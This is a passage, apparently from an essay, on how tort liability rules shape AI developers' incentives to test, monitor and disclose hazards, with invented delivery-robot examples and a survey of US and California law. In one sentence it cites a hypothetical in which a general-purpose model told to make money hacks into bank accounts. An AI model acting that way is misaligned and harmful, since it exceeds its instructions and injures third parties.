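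Some courts have held defendants liable in proportion to the chance that they caused the harm. Under this rule, the company would pay about 45% of $50m after every pile-up, whatever the cause. Since the chance of some pile-up is 22%, its expected payment is $5m, which equals the expected loss from its robots. If it spent $2m on tests, its share would fall to 3 in 15 and its expected payment to $1.5m, so it would again have the right incentive. But this works only if the court knows how dangerous the company's robots are. Shavell points out that when courts use market share as a stand-in, a firm pays no less for making its product safer. Even the developer may find it hard to estimate how dangerous an opaque learning system is.

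### Several firms in a chain

A developer may also take too little care because it expects others to pay part of any loss. Suppose the robot company, the firm that supplies its maps and the firm that operates the fleet will each pay a third of any loss under strict liability, but only the robot company can run the tests. Its share of a loss is about $16.7m. Its expected cost, including testing, is about $1.7m if it does nothing, $2m if it spends $1m on tests and $2.5m if it spends $2m. It therefore does nothing, although spending $2m would lower the three firms' combined expected cost by $1.5m. The robot company's expected costs are the same if a single firm will have to pay everything and it puts its own chance of being that firm at one in three.

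A negligence rule works better here. When the other two firms have taken due care, the robot company will pay the whole $50m if it skimps on tests, so it spends $2m on them. This is one of the few cases in which a fault-based rule gives a stronger incentive than strict liability, and that advantage depends on the court knowing what each firm should have done.

The other two firms could also agree by contract to pay the robot company to run the tests. Li and colleagues doubt that firms in an AI supply chain can always do this, because the firms know different things about the system and may disagree about the risk. Legislators could instead put the whole residual loss on one firm, as Guerra and colleagues propose for manufacturers. But it isn't always obvious which firm is the manufacturer. A driverless car may depend on satellite navigation, road data and cloud services while it runs, and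 Li and colleagues think it is becoming hard to distinguish making such a system from operating it.

### Developers that cannot pay

A firm is *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Suppose the robot company is a start-up with $15m. If it causes a $50m accident, it can lose only that $15m. With no tests, its expected payment is 10% of $15m, or $1.5m. Spending $1m on tests brings its expected total cost to $1.9m, and spending $2m brings it to $2.45m, so it spends nothing. These figures are the same as for the company that paid in three cases out of ten, because $15m is 30% of $50m.

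The sums change slightly if money spent on tests would otherwise have gone to victims. After spending $1m on tests, the company has only $14m left to lose, so its total cost is $1.84m. Shavell discusses the possibility that this effect could make a poor firm spend too much on care. The effect is small when accidents are unlikely, and in this example the company still runs no tests.

A negligence rule can sometimes make a firm take care when strict liability cannot. Suppose the firm has $22m. Under strict liability, its expected cost is $2.2m if it runs no tests and $2.66m if it spends $2m on them, so it runs none. Under negligence, spending $2m on tests frees it from liability and is cheaper than risking $2.2m, so it takes due care. With only $15m, it would run no tests under either rule.

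One remedy is to charge the firm before any accident. The start-up could not pay $50m, but it could pay a tax equal to its expected harm, which would be $5m with no tests and $1.5m with $2m of tests. Its total costs would match those in the strict liability column of the table, so it would spend $2m on tests. To set this tax, the state would have to know the risk at each level of testing. An insurer that adjusted its premiums to the firm's precautions could have the same effect.

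The law can also use what Shavell describes as *vicarious liability*, which makes one party pay for harm that another caused. This is useful if the party paying is richer and can influence the one that caused the harm. If a grocer's carelessness causes its robot to hit a pedestrian, the robot company might have to pay whatever damages the grocer cannot. The company would then have a reason to train its customers or sell them robots that are harder to misuse.

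### Are large AI developers judgment-proof?

The largest developers can pay for ordinary accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each, so a $50m judgment would barely affect their finances. Among smaller developers, Trout reports annualised revenue of less than $10m for Imbue and about $30m for Mistral. Each would have needed more than a year's revenue to pay for the accident in the table, unless investors helped.

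Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asks whether developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. He chose that sum because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one firm. He concludes that the big technology companies could survive it, but that many start-ups plausibly could not, because most of their assets were intangible or consisted of staff, who could leave. He found OpenAI's position unclear, because its investors might have provided the money or rushed to sell.

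Trout's figures date from mid-2025 or earlier, and he stresses how volatile the start-ups are. OpenAI's revenue grew from $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024, and investors valued the company at $300 billion in March 2025. Such growth makes it easier to pay a $20 billion judgment, but a valuation is not cash, and a disaster large enough to lead to that judgment would also frighten investors.

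Trout had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the main distortion in the industry, and says his conclusion surprised him. He now gives more weight to other pressures, such as the race for market share. He asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, and doubts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act much differently. If he is right, the threat of $20 billion in damages may not change their behavior much either.

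A catastrophe could still bankrupt any of these companies. If courts valued each life at only $1m, a system that killed a million people would create a liability of $1 trillion, more than the net assets of any company on Trout's list. In an essay in Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that once the harm is enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to prevent more. It would save nothing by reducing the deaths in the worst case from two million to one million.

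The fear of bankruptcy would still partly deter a rich company. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected loss is $1 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose only a tenth of that $10 trillion, so its expected loss is $100 million. It has reason to spend a good deal on prevention, but has only about a tenth as much at stake as it should. A start-up worth $1 billion has an expected loss of only $100,000.

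Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, argues that judgment-proofness (the inability to pay damages in full) may defeat tort law if AI develops in ways its designers did not intend, and recommends safety regulation before any harm occurs. This view of tort law seems too pessimistic for ordinary accidents at a rich company, but it is much more persuasive for small developers and for catastrophes at developers of any size.

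### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil tries to make liability work even for disasters that no company could pay for. He thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in such disasters, so ordinary damages don't address most of it. He proposes that courts impose punitive damages in smaller cases, where the company can pay the victims but the accident reveals a risk of something far worse. The company would then pay for the catastrophe in advance, in proportion to its probability.

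The company worth $1 trillion bears $100m of the $1 billion expected loss from a catastrophe and ignores the other $900m. Suppose the same weakness in its system also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $10m accident. If a court added $9 billion in punitive damages after that accident, the company's expected payment would rise by $900m, exactly the amount it had ignored. The start-up could not pay $9 billion, but its chance of bankruptcy would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, so its expected loss would rise from $100,000 to about $100m.

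In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, Weil says that current American law falls short because it requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. He would apply strict liability and make punitive damages more widely available. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for conduct that falls far below what is acceptable, so a careful developer would not have to pay them. Weil therefore needs judges or legislators to allow punitive damages without blame. Some will find it unfair to charge a careful company $9 billion for an accident that cost $10 million. He can reply that the payment reflects the larger risk the company imposed on everyone.

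The court would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the same formula would give punitive damages of $90 million instead of $9 billion, and there would be no accident statistics to show which estimate was right. Ordinary strict liability is attractive partly because a court can wait for the harm and measure it. Under Weil's proposal, courts would lose that advantage for the largest risks.

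Companies might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe without making the catastrophe less likely. A developer could patch the behaviour that got it sued and leave the underlying weakness in place. It would then avoid punitive damages, and everyone would lose the warning that further accidents would have given. Weil acknowledges this danger. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective further precautions against the smaller accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and he would give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated.

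This condition stops courts from rewarding superficial patches. But if a superficial patch is the cheapest way to prevent the smaller accident, the condition rules out punitive damages, and the company again has too little reason to fix the underlying weakness. A company that expects a $9 billion penalty for a revealing accident also has a strong reason to hide the accident or settle quickly with the victims. And some catastrophes may happen without a smaller accident first.

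Weil says that most objections come from people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that his proposals are politically realistic. Others, including Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, accept the danger but see tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulators can act. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Besides punitive damages, he would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models became more dangerous, according to an advertisement for his February talk (Harvard College, 2026). Insurance would help with start-ups that could never pay a $9 billion penalty, at least up to the amount that insurers were willing to cover.

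## What if the harm could not have been foreseen?

The company that tested its software for each city knew roughly how likely an accident was, but the company whose robot hit the child did not, because nobody had thought of the danger before the robot learned its shortcut. In *Liability for Unknown Risks*, Faure, Visscher and Weber report Schäfer and Ott's argument that liability cannot make anyone more careful about such a danger. A company that has no idea its robots might cut across car parks cannot know that a check at car park exits would help, however much it would have to pay after an accident.

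Schäfer and Ott say much the same about the activity level. The company cannot work out how many robots are too many if it doesn't know what they might do. It may still leave the business for fear of liability it cannot predict, which is a loss if the robots were worth having.

But a company can suspect there are dangers it has not found and spend money looking for them. Schäfer and Ott accept that liability can encourage this. In the standard analysis, Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), the effect depends on whether the law lets a company use its own ignorance as a defence.

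### Paying a developer to look

The figures here are invented. Before release, the robot company thinks there is a 5% chance that a new version of its software contains a hidden hazard, which would cause $100m of harm. A $1m test would show for certain whether the hazard is there, and a $10m fix would remove it.

If the company doesn't test, the expected loss is $5m. Paying for the fix without testing would cost $10m to prevent $5m of expected harm. If the company tests, it spends $1m and has a 5% chance of needing the $10m fix, so the expected cost is $1.5m. Testing therefore saves society $3.5m. In general, if the chance of a hazard is q, the loss is L, the fix costs F and the test costs T, the test is worth running when T + qF is less than both qL and F.

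The company's own expected costs, in millions of dollars, depend on the liability rule.

| Rule | Cost without the test | Cost with the test | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 1 | Doesn't test |
| Strict liability | 5 | 1.5 | Tests |
| Negligence, judged by what it knew | 0 | 1.5 | Doesn't test |
| Negligence, judged by what it should have known | 5 | 1.5 | Tests |

Strict liability again makes the company's costs equal to society's, so it tests exactly when the test is worth running.

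Now suppose that courts ask whether the company took reasonable care given what it knew. If it never tested, it knew only that there was a 5% chance of a hazard. A sensible court would not blame it for failing to spend $10m on a fix, so it pays nothing. If it tests and finds the hazard, it must pay for the fix or face a $100m judgment. The company would refuse even a free test, because testing would expose it to a 5% chance of a $10m bill.

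This rule is the closest of the four to Matthias's view of blame, since it excuses the company for what it did not know. Under this rule, the claim that responsibility gaps make developers careless is correct, because a company that pays only when it is to blame, and is to blame only for dangers it knew about, does better by staying ignorant.

The result changes if courts ask what the company should have known. The test was worth running, so a company that skipped it was negligent and pays the $100m if the hazard is there. *Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015) describes two versions of this rule in Shavell's model. In one, the court asks whether the company did the research that was worth doing and whether it took enough care. In the other, the court looks only at care, but holds the company to the standard of one that had done that research. Both versions lead to the right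 amount of testing.

### What should a developer have known?

To apply this standard, a court needs to know about the test, and for a new kind of machine only the developer may know about it. Courts may therefore fall back on what other firms do. Boyd and Ingberman's *Should 'State of the Art' Safety Be a Defense Against Liability?* (1995) finds that how excusing a "state of the art" product affects safety depends on whether courts compare the product with customary practice or with the most advanced technology. According to Faure and colleagues, later work by Boyd and Ingberman finds that judging by custom tends to produce too little safety and judging by the most advanced technology too much.

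Faure and colleagues propose that courts should expect more knowledge from those who can get it more cheaply. A grocer who uses a robot would not have to read papers on reinforcement learning, but the company that built it might have to know more than any published paper contains, because its engineers see the first odd reports from customers. Many legal systems offer a complete excuse, called the development-risk defence, when science had not yet discovered a danger. On this view, the excuse should not be complete, because the company might have discovered the danger at a lower cost than the harm this would have prevented.

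A company judged only by what it knew may still test if ignorance is expensive. Suppose a court would expect a company that has not tested to pay people to walk behind its robots, which would cost $2m and halve the expected loss. If the company can instead test and expect to pay $1.5m, because it could send the walkers home once it had ruled out or fixed the hazard, it will test. If the walkers cost only $1m, it will keep them and not test. The company is drawn to the test because it will probably get good news and be able to stop paying the walkers. The test is valuable to pedestrians because it might reveal a hazard, but that result would only cost the company money.

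Testing can also be worth more to an industry than to any one firm. Suppose five companies buy the same navigation model, and each faces a 5% chance of paying $15m for a hazard in it. Each has an expected loss of $0.75m, so none will pay $1m for a test, even though their combined expected loss is $3.75m. This problem is likely to be common, because many companies build products on an AI model that another developer trained. A regulator could run the test once for all five companies, or the law could put the whole liability on the firm that supplied the model. Ben-Shahar's survey of the economics of causation, *Causation and Forseeability* (2000), cites two writers who suspect that making the party best placed to do safety research fully liable would work better than dividing liability among several parties.

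### Dangers that no test reveals

It may be impossible for any test to find the hazard before release. The company could still let the robots into one district at a time, watch what they do and keep a way to shut them all down at once. Suppose these safeguards cost $2m and cut the expected loss by 60%, from $5m to $2m. The total cost, including the expected loss, falls from $5m to $4m, so the safeguards are worth buying even though nobody can identify the hazard in advance.

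This weakens Schäfer and Ott's argument about care. Some precautions, such as a check at car park exits, work only against a known danger, but a firm can limit the damage from surprises without knowing what they will be. Under strict liability, the company buys the safeguard because its total cost is $4m with it and $5m without it. Under negligence, it buys the safeguard only if courts count it as part of due care. In that case, it pays $2m for the safeguard instead of risking $5m in liability. Otherwise, it owes no damages either way and saves $2m by not buying the safeguard.

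It is hard to predict whether courts would count a limited, monitored release as a precaution. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim's lawyer identifies a missing precaution and explains how it would have prevented the accident. A lawyer could easily say that the developer should have released the system in one district first, and a court could probably see that this would have helped. The court would find it harder to say how large the district should have been or how many people should have watched the logs.

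Legislators could also adopt strict liability but exclude harms that nobody could have foreseen, as Li and colleagues recommend. Suppose the same safeguard would also cut an expected loss of $2m from familiar accidents by 60%, saving $1.2m. If the company pays only for familiar accidents, it won't spend $2m on the safeguard to save $1.2m. If it pays for all accidents, the safeguard saves it $4.2m. Ben-Shahar, crediting Shavell, gives the general result that an injurer under strict liability takes too little care if the law excludes harms that its care could have reduced. Including harms that no care could have reduced does not make it take too much care, because extra spending would not lower its liability. But including them could make the liability large enough to stop a useful activity.

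All of this assumes that the company can estimate the chance of a surprise. A company that has released twenty versions and found a serious surprise in one has some basis for estimating 5%, but a company releasing its first product, or one far more capable than anything before it, has very little. Franzoni (2015), in *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity*, models people who don't know the probability of harm and dislike not knowing it. In his model, strict liability is better when the injurer minds the uncertainty less than the victim and can estimate the risk more precisely, which is plausible when the injurer is a large developer and the victim is a pedestrian. Negligence is better when the harm is spread over a very large number of people, because each then bears only a little of the uncertainty. But the model leaves out risks that science could not have known, and it assumes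 that everyone's estimate is right on average.

A company that cannot estimate a risk at all may stay out of the market. Faure and colleagues describe a swine flu vaccine that US manufacturers would sell only after the federal government agreed to be the sole defendant in any lawsuit over its side effects. They also cite Peter Huber's worry that a firm may keep selling an old product with familiar dangers when a new one would be safer. In the simplest model this would not happen, since a company that pays for every injury saves money by switching to the safer product. It could happen if managers fear an unknown liability more than a known one, or if no insurer will cover the unknown one.

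Faure and colleagues therefore see the strongest case for caution about liability where a product, such as a cancer drug, brings large benefits that its maker cannot charge for. Some AI systems may bring such benefits, but one that only makes grocery delivery slightly faster probably doesn't.

### Judging by hindsight

After the robots cause a pile-up, should a court judge the company by what people know at the trial, or only by what someone could have known when it released them? Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*, points out that American courts often admit knowledge that came from a product's use and was not available when the manufacturer designed it, and cites the asbestos cases as a prominent example.

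Judging companies in hindsight stops them from using the excuse that nobody knew, but it can also lead them to spend too much on precautions. Suppose the monitoring and staged release cost $4m instead of $2m. They would still prevent only $3m of expected harm, so they would not be worth buying. But after a $100m accident, a court can see that they would have prevented $60m of harm, and it will find the company negligent for leaving them out. A company that bought them owes nothing, even for the remaining $40m. The company will therefore buy them, because $4m is less than the expected judgment of $5m it would face without them.

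A company may also do too much research. If the $10m fix for the hazard that a test can reveal would only halve the $100m loss, the test would be worth at most $2m to society. But a company that expects courts to judge it by the true danger would pay up to $4.5m for the test, because finding the hazard and applying the fix would also free it from liability for the half of the loss that the fix doesn't prevent.

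Both distortions disappear if a negligent company pays only for the harm that its missing precaution would have prevented. Ben-Shahar's survey illustrates this with an example from Marcel Kahan, in which a stadium owner builds a nine-foot fence but should have built a ten-foot one. The owner should pay for damage by balls that cross the fence at a height of nine to ten feet, but not by balls that would have cleared a proper fence. Under this rule, the robot company would expect to pay $3m for leaving out the $4m safeguard, so it would rightly leave it out. It would also pay no more than $2m for the test. The court would have to work out what would have happened with the precaution in place, which is easier for a fence than for a fleet of robots that learn.

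Judging a company by the knowledge available at release also has faults. According to Goeschl and Pfrommer, Ben-Shahar shows that this standard and the hindsight standard each lead to either too much or too little care, except that judging by knowledge at release gives the right incentives for investing in safety devices before the product goes on sale. Faure and colleagues conclude that neither standard can be called better in the abstract. A standard based on what the company should have known avoids the worst faults of both, provided that judges don't assume a danger was obvious because they know it led to harm.

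### When society learns from use

Shavell's company learned about the hazard from a private test. But some dangers become apparent only when many people use a product. Goeschl and Pfrommer cite a study claiming that more than half of the drugs approved in the United States have serious side effects that the trials before approval missed.

They model a technology that may or may not be dangerous over two periods. Everyone agrees that the chance of danger is p. If it is dangerous, a user who spends x on care causes expected harm of h(x). Users gain different amounts from the technology. If enough of them use it in the first period, everyone knows by the second whether it is dangerous. Under strict liability, someone whose benefit is b uses it only if b is at least x + p·h(x). No user counts the value of what everyone else would learn.

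Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new robot design has a 50% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would cause $10m of harm per city per year. It would earn its operator $3m a year in the best city, and a different operator $2m a year in each of nine others. The expected harm of $5m exceeds the earnings in every city. But a one-year trial in the best city would have an expected net cost to society of only $2m, and if the design proved safe, operators in all ten cities could use it the next year and earn $21m in total. There is a 50% chance of this, so the trial's expected benefit is $10.5m, or $8.5m after subtracting its cost.

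Under strict liability, the trial doesn't happen because the operator in the best city would expect to lose $2m in the first year and gain only $1.5m in the second. The other nine operators would gain from what it had learned. Under negligence, pedestrians bear the expected harm if the operator takes due care, so it has a reason to go first. If due care were cheap, however, all ten operators would start at once. The court can prevent this by requiring precautions that cost $2.5m per city, which only the best city's operator can afford. Society would gain $6m even if those precautions prevented no harm.

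Goeschl and Pfrommer prove a more general version. If the benefits and dangers are large, and the only good reason to use the technology in the first period is what society would learn, a well-designed negligence rule is better than strict liability. If some people should use it even without that learning, strict liability works. In the second period, when there is nothing more to learn, strict liability is always best. Under the negligence rule, the court must set due care partly to limit the number of users, so the level it requires generally differs from the level that would be best for safety alone.

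The pedestrians in the best city might object that they bear the harm from which everyone else learns. Society could instead keep strict liability and pay the operator a little over $0.5m to go first. The victims would then receive compensation, and society would gain the full $8.5m. Goeschl and Pfrommer compare only liability rules, so their model does not include this option.

Their argument is also weaker if one company serves every city. That company would gain $10.5m from a trial costing $2m and would run it even under strict liability. A large AI developer whose customers all use the same model is in a similar position, since it can apply what it learns from one customer to all the others. Its rivals also learn from its accidents, so it doesn't capture all the benefit, but it captures far more than a farmer does by planting a new crop, one of Goeschl and Pfrommer's examples.

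### When society learns from lawsuits

There are some dangers that nobody thinks of. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2019), in *Tort Liability and Unawareness*, call this *unawareness*, and give the extreme example that no one in the 1980s was aware that supporting anti-Soviet fighters in Afghanistan could lead to the destruction of the World Trade Center. A company that is unaware in this sense has not even considered that there might be a 5% chance of some unspecified hazard.

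Their model describes how beliefs change once such a danger is discovered. Suppose the robot industry used to think that a delivery had a 90% chance of going smoothly and a 10% chance of ending in a scrape. Then a robot causes a pile-up, which nobody had imagined. If people come to believe that the chance of a pile-up is 2%, the probabilities of the other two outcomes fall in proportion, to 88.2% and 9.8%, so a smooth delivery is still nine times as likely as a scrape. This method, known as reverse Bayesianism, does not by itself determine the 2%. Chakravarty and colleagues obtain that figure by also assuming that the outcomes of different activities are independent.

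Neither negligence nor strict liability leads anyone to guard against a pile-up before the first one. Afterwards, every company learns from a lawsuit under either rule that pile-ups can happen. Under negligence, the court also states how much care the company should have taken. If the court says that the company should have bought a $2m sensor to prevent a $100m pile-up, other companies can infer that the court puts the chance of a pile-up at 2% or more. Under strict liability, the court only orders payment, and each company has to work out the chance for itself. Chakravarty and colleagues argue that this gives negligence an important advantage.

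This advantage depends on the accuracy of the court's estimate. The model assumes that the court sets due care correctly, but a real judge with one accident and two paid experts may well be wrong, and every company that relies on the judgment will then make the same mistake. Companies could also learn from accident investigators. If investigators published their findings, companies under strict liability could use them and would have good reason to read them.

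### Keeping test results secret

So far, we have assumed that companies can choose whether to learn about a hazard, but not whether to hide what they have learned. Faure and colleagues note that Ben-Shahar departs from Shavell's analysis here, because a company judged by what it knew may do research in the hope of good news and try to keep any bad news secret. For example, if the robot company runs the $1m test that could replace its $2m of walkers and finds the hazard, it can either pay $10m for the fix or hide the report, keep the walkers and claim that it never tested. Hiding the report is $8m cheaper as long as nobody finds it.

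A duty to disclose test results can make this better or worse. Firms do not want to reveal bad news about their products, and disclosure would help consumers decide what to buy and how to use it (Polinsky and Shavell 2012). But a firm that has to publish whatever it finds may prefer not to test, and Polinsky and Shavell note that liability for failing to disclose can have the same effect. Under strict liability, they find, it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory, because consumers who expect full compensation do not need to know the risk. This applies to people who choose a product, but a pedestrian who did not choose the robot might still want to know the risk in order to avoid car parks where it is used.

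Under strict liability, the company has no reason to keep its own engineers from discovering a hazard if victims always collect, but they may not. If victims could trace the harm to the robots in only one case out of five, the company in the testing example would expect to pay $1m without the test and $1.5m with it, so it would not test. A test that did not lead to a complete fix could make things worse for the company by giving victims the proof they lacked.

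Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, examines harm that nobody can know about until some early consumers have suffered it. Lee finds that a seller that is strictly liable and pays ordinary compensation has two bad incentives. It may secretly test too much, so that it can drop the product or try to fix it and make the public less likely to detect the harm. It may also test too little, for fear that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result.

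A hypothetical case shows why secret testing can be excessive. Ten early users of a household robot have each suffered a $1m injury, and none of them knows that the robot caused it. If the company discovers the fault first and quietly withdraws the robot, nobody may ever make the connection, and the company keeps the $10m it owes them. It would therefore pay a lot to discover the fault early, even if few robots were still in use and withdrawing them would prevent hardly any further harm. The $10m it saves is no gain to society, because it comes at the users' expense.

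Lee shows that strict liability can lead to the right amount of testing only if the damages for the unknowable harm are punitive and vary with what happened. Courts would find such damages hard to administer. Giving the seller immunity for that harm is a simpler way to remove the inefficiency. A company that owes the ten early users nothing has no reason to hide their injuries, so it can test openly and warn everyone else.

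This is the strongest argument here for exempting a developer from liability when nobody could have foreseen the harm. It holds only if no effort by the developer could have revealed the harm before people got hurt. If the $2m safeguard could have limited the damage, immunity would remove the developer's reason to buy it. Courts would also have to decide whether a harm was impossible to discover or whether nobody had looked for it, and a developer that wanted immunity would present every accident as unknowable.

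### Systems that change after release

Shavell's test applies to hazards that are already in the product. It suits a language model whose weights stay fixed after release, at least for faults that appear whenever a user asks a question that triggers them. It suits the delivery robot less well, because the robot had not yet learned the shortcut in its first week. The company could simulate twelve weeks of learning before sale, but the simulation would reveal only some of what would happen on real streets. With the figures in the testing example, a $1m test that finds fewer than about 22% of hazards costs more than it saves. Monitoring and staged release are therefore likely to matter more for such robots than testing before sale.

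Goeschl and Pfrommer's assumption that society learns from use fits learning systems better, but in their model the answer, once learned, never changes. A year of safe driving is weaker evidence about a robot whose behavior has since changed. Their model also assumes that the whole public sees the evidence, but while a pedestrian can see a collision, only the company can see the forty times a robot nearly caused one.

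A learning system also gives its developer new decisions to make after the sale. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, repeat Kaplow and Shavell's point that information is useful only if it arrives before the decision it could affect. A toaster maker's most important decision is the design, and later information comes too late for the toasters already sold. But the robot company can change its software at any time. The robot began to cut across the car park in week nine and hit the child in week twelve, so the company had three weeks in which it could have found the danger in its logs.

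Liability therefore depends largely on the date courts use to judge what the company should have known. The accident was unforeseeable on the day of sale, but by week twelve a company that kept logs and read them would have foreseen it. If courts use the later date, a company that did neither was arguably negligent, which gives developers a reason to keep monitoring their systems after sale. But if courts asked only what the company actually knew, it could again excuse itself by keeping no logs.

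Even a developer that has noticed a fault may hesitate to correct it. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, examines this problem for ordinary goods. Suppose an update would cost the robot company $1m and prevent $5m of expected harm, but announcing it would alert people whom the robots had already injured, who would then claim $6m. Counting those claims, the update would cost the company $7m, so it would wait. Because software can be updated remotely, the company could instead install the update overnight without telling anyone. This would protect other children, but the family of a child already injured might never learn why the robot had turned in behind the hedge.

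## Who pays for unforeseen AI harm under current law?

Whether the robot company has to pay for the child's injury depends partly on where it happens. In most American states, the family would have to show that the company was careless or that the robot was badly designed. In the European Union, for robots sold from 9 December 2026, they would have to show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The company can be liable under either system even if nobody predicted that this robot would cut behind this hedge, but some unforeseen harm goes uncompensated under both.

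### What an American developer has to foresee

Tort law, under which people sue for injuries, differs between the fifty states, and judges have made most of it. Under negligence, the most general claim, a company owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk and pays if its lack of care injures someone. Victims usually cannot recover damages for an unforeseeable injury, which might seem to exempt the makers of Matthias's machines.

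Failing to foresee exactly how an injury would happen usually doesn't excuse a company. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. Anyone who sells a heavy machine that drives along pavements can foresee that it will run into somebody, even if they can't foresee where or how. Choi also finds it unpersuasive to argue that the AI system's own behaviour breaks the causal link between the developer and the injury, as a stranger's crime sometimes does. A developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible for the resulting harm. It has a better excuse if another firm has retrained the model and the model now behaves quite differently.

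Some harms are of a kind nobody expected. Suppose that in winter the robots learn to wait against warm boiler flues because cold drains their batteries. One of them blocks a flue, and carbon monoxide fills the flat above. The company expected collisions, not poisoning, so a court might call the poisoning unforeseeable. But the court could instead describe the harm more broadly, as an injury caused by a robot stopping in a bad place, and find that the company should have foreseen it.

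*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that courts sometimes deem an injury unforeseeable because it seems unfair to make the defendant pay. In one of its examples, a user tells a general-purpose model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer predicted this, but the paper says the developer could arguably have foreseen it. It adds that public warnings about misuse from experts and AI companies make it harder for a developer to call misuse unforeseeable. Warnings about models that misbehave by themselves should likewise make that behavior harder to call unforeseeable.

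Even if the harm was foreseeable, the family has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. On Choi's account, a reasonable developer knows the commonly used techniques but does not have to use cutting-edge research that few people have put into practice. Following industry practice is no excuse if the whole industry is careless. The company therefore has to pay if a reasonable company would have reviewed newly learned routes and it did not, but probably not if its staff reviewed the routes carefully and missed one. American negligence law thus leaves victims to bear two kinds of loss. One is the occasional harm of an unforeseeable kind, like the blocked flue. The other, which is probably much more common, is harm that everyone could foresee in general and that happened despite reasonable care.

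Some victims have no claim even against a careless developer. Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses, so a shop that lost a day's sales because a robot blocked the street would probably get nothing. A person whose bank password was stolen with an AI system's help may never find out that AI was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because enormous damages seem unfair, which weakens the deterrent against those harms.

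### Bad designs and dangerous activities

The family could also sue over the robot itself. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability, which lawyers often call strict, as a mixture of strict standards and standards close to negligence, in proportions that vary by state. They also report that courts have mostly not treated software as a product unless it is part of a physical one. The delivery robot therefore qualifies more easily than a chatbot does. The treatment of software may be changing. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists the first major batch of lawsuits about general-purpose models. In one of them, against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead in 2025.

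The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the case law, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks. The alternative must have been feasible given the state of the art when the company sold the product. A robot that waits for approval before using a new route would probably have been feasible. The company might object that the robot had not learned the shortcut when it was sold. The family could reply that the design was already flawed because it let the robot adopt a new route without any check.

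Some courts judge a design with hindsight, which is harsher on companies. In other courts, a design claim mostly succeeds against the same companies as a negligence claim, those that left out a sensible safeguard. Choi says most of product liability is now based on ideas of reasonableness.

American courts do impose strict liability for *abnormally dangerous activities*, such as storing explosives in a town or keeping a tiger. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how unusual it is in the community. Using delivery robots is unlikely to qualify, because they injure only one or a few people at a time, the $200 route check removes more than half the risk, and the robots may soon be common.

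Developing the most powerful AI systems is a better candidate for the list of abnormally dangerous activities, because only a few firms do it and the systems might, for example, carry out cyberattacks by themselves. But courts rarely add to the list, and they typically do not apply the rule to a manufacturer once it has sold the dangerous object. The Institute's summary of the rule also requires a foreseeable risk, so even this form of strict liability might not cover a danger that nobody had imagined.

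### California's ban on blaming the machine

In October 2025, California enacted AB 316 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025), which seems to be aimed directly at responsibility gaps. Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

Hardly anyone had tried this argument. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gives one example, from Canada. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral at full fare and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The committee's staff knew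 of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence, so the law mainly rules out a defence that might have worked in future.

Under AB 316, the robot company can still argue to a Californian jury that nobody could have foreseen what the robot would do, which is most of Matthias's argument. This defense is more useful than the one the law bars, that the robot caused the harm on its own. Business groups feared that the bill would exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, but the final text expressly allows it. AB 316 also doesn't create a new duty to pay, so the family still has to prove negligence or a defect.

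The law may nevertheless weaken one incentive to build robots that seem more like people. Danaher worried that manufacturers could use such robots to shift blame. But no court has accepted the autonomy defence, which would have let manufacturers shift the damages as well.

### Learning after sale in European law

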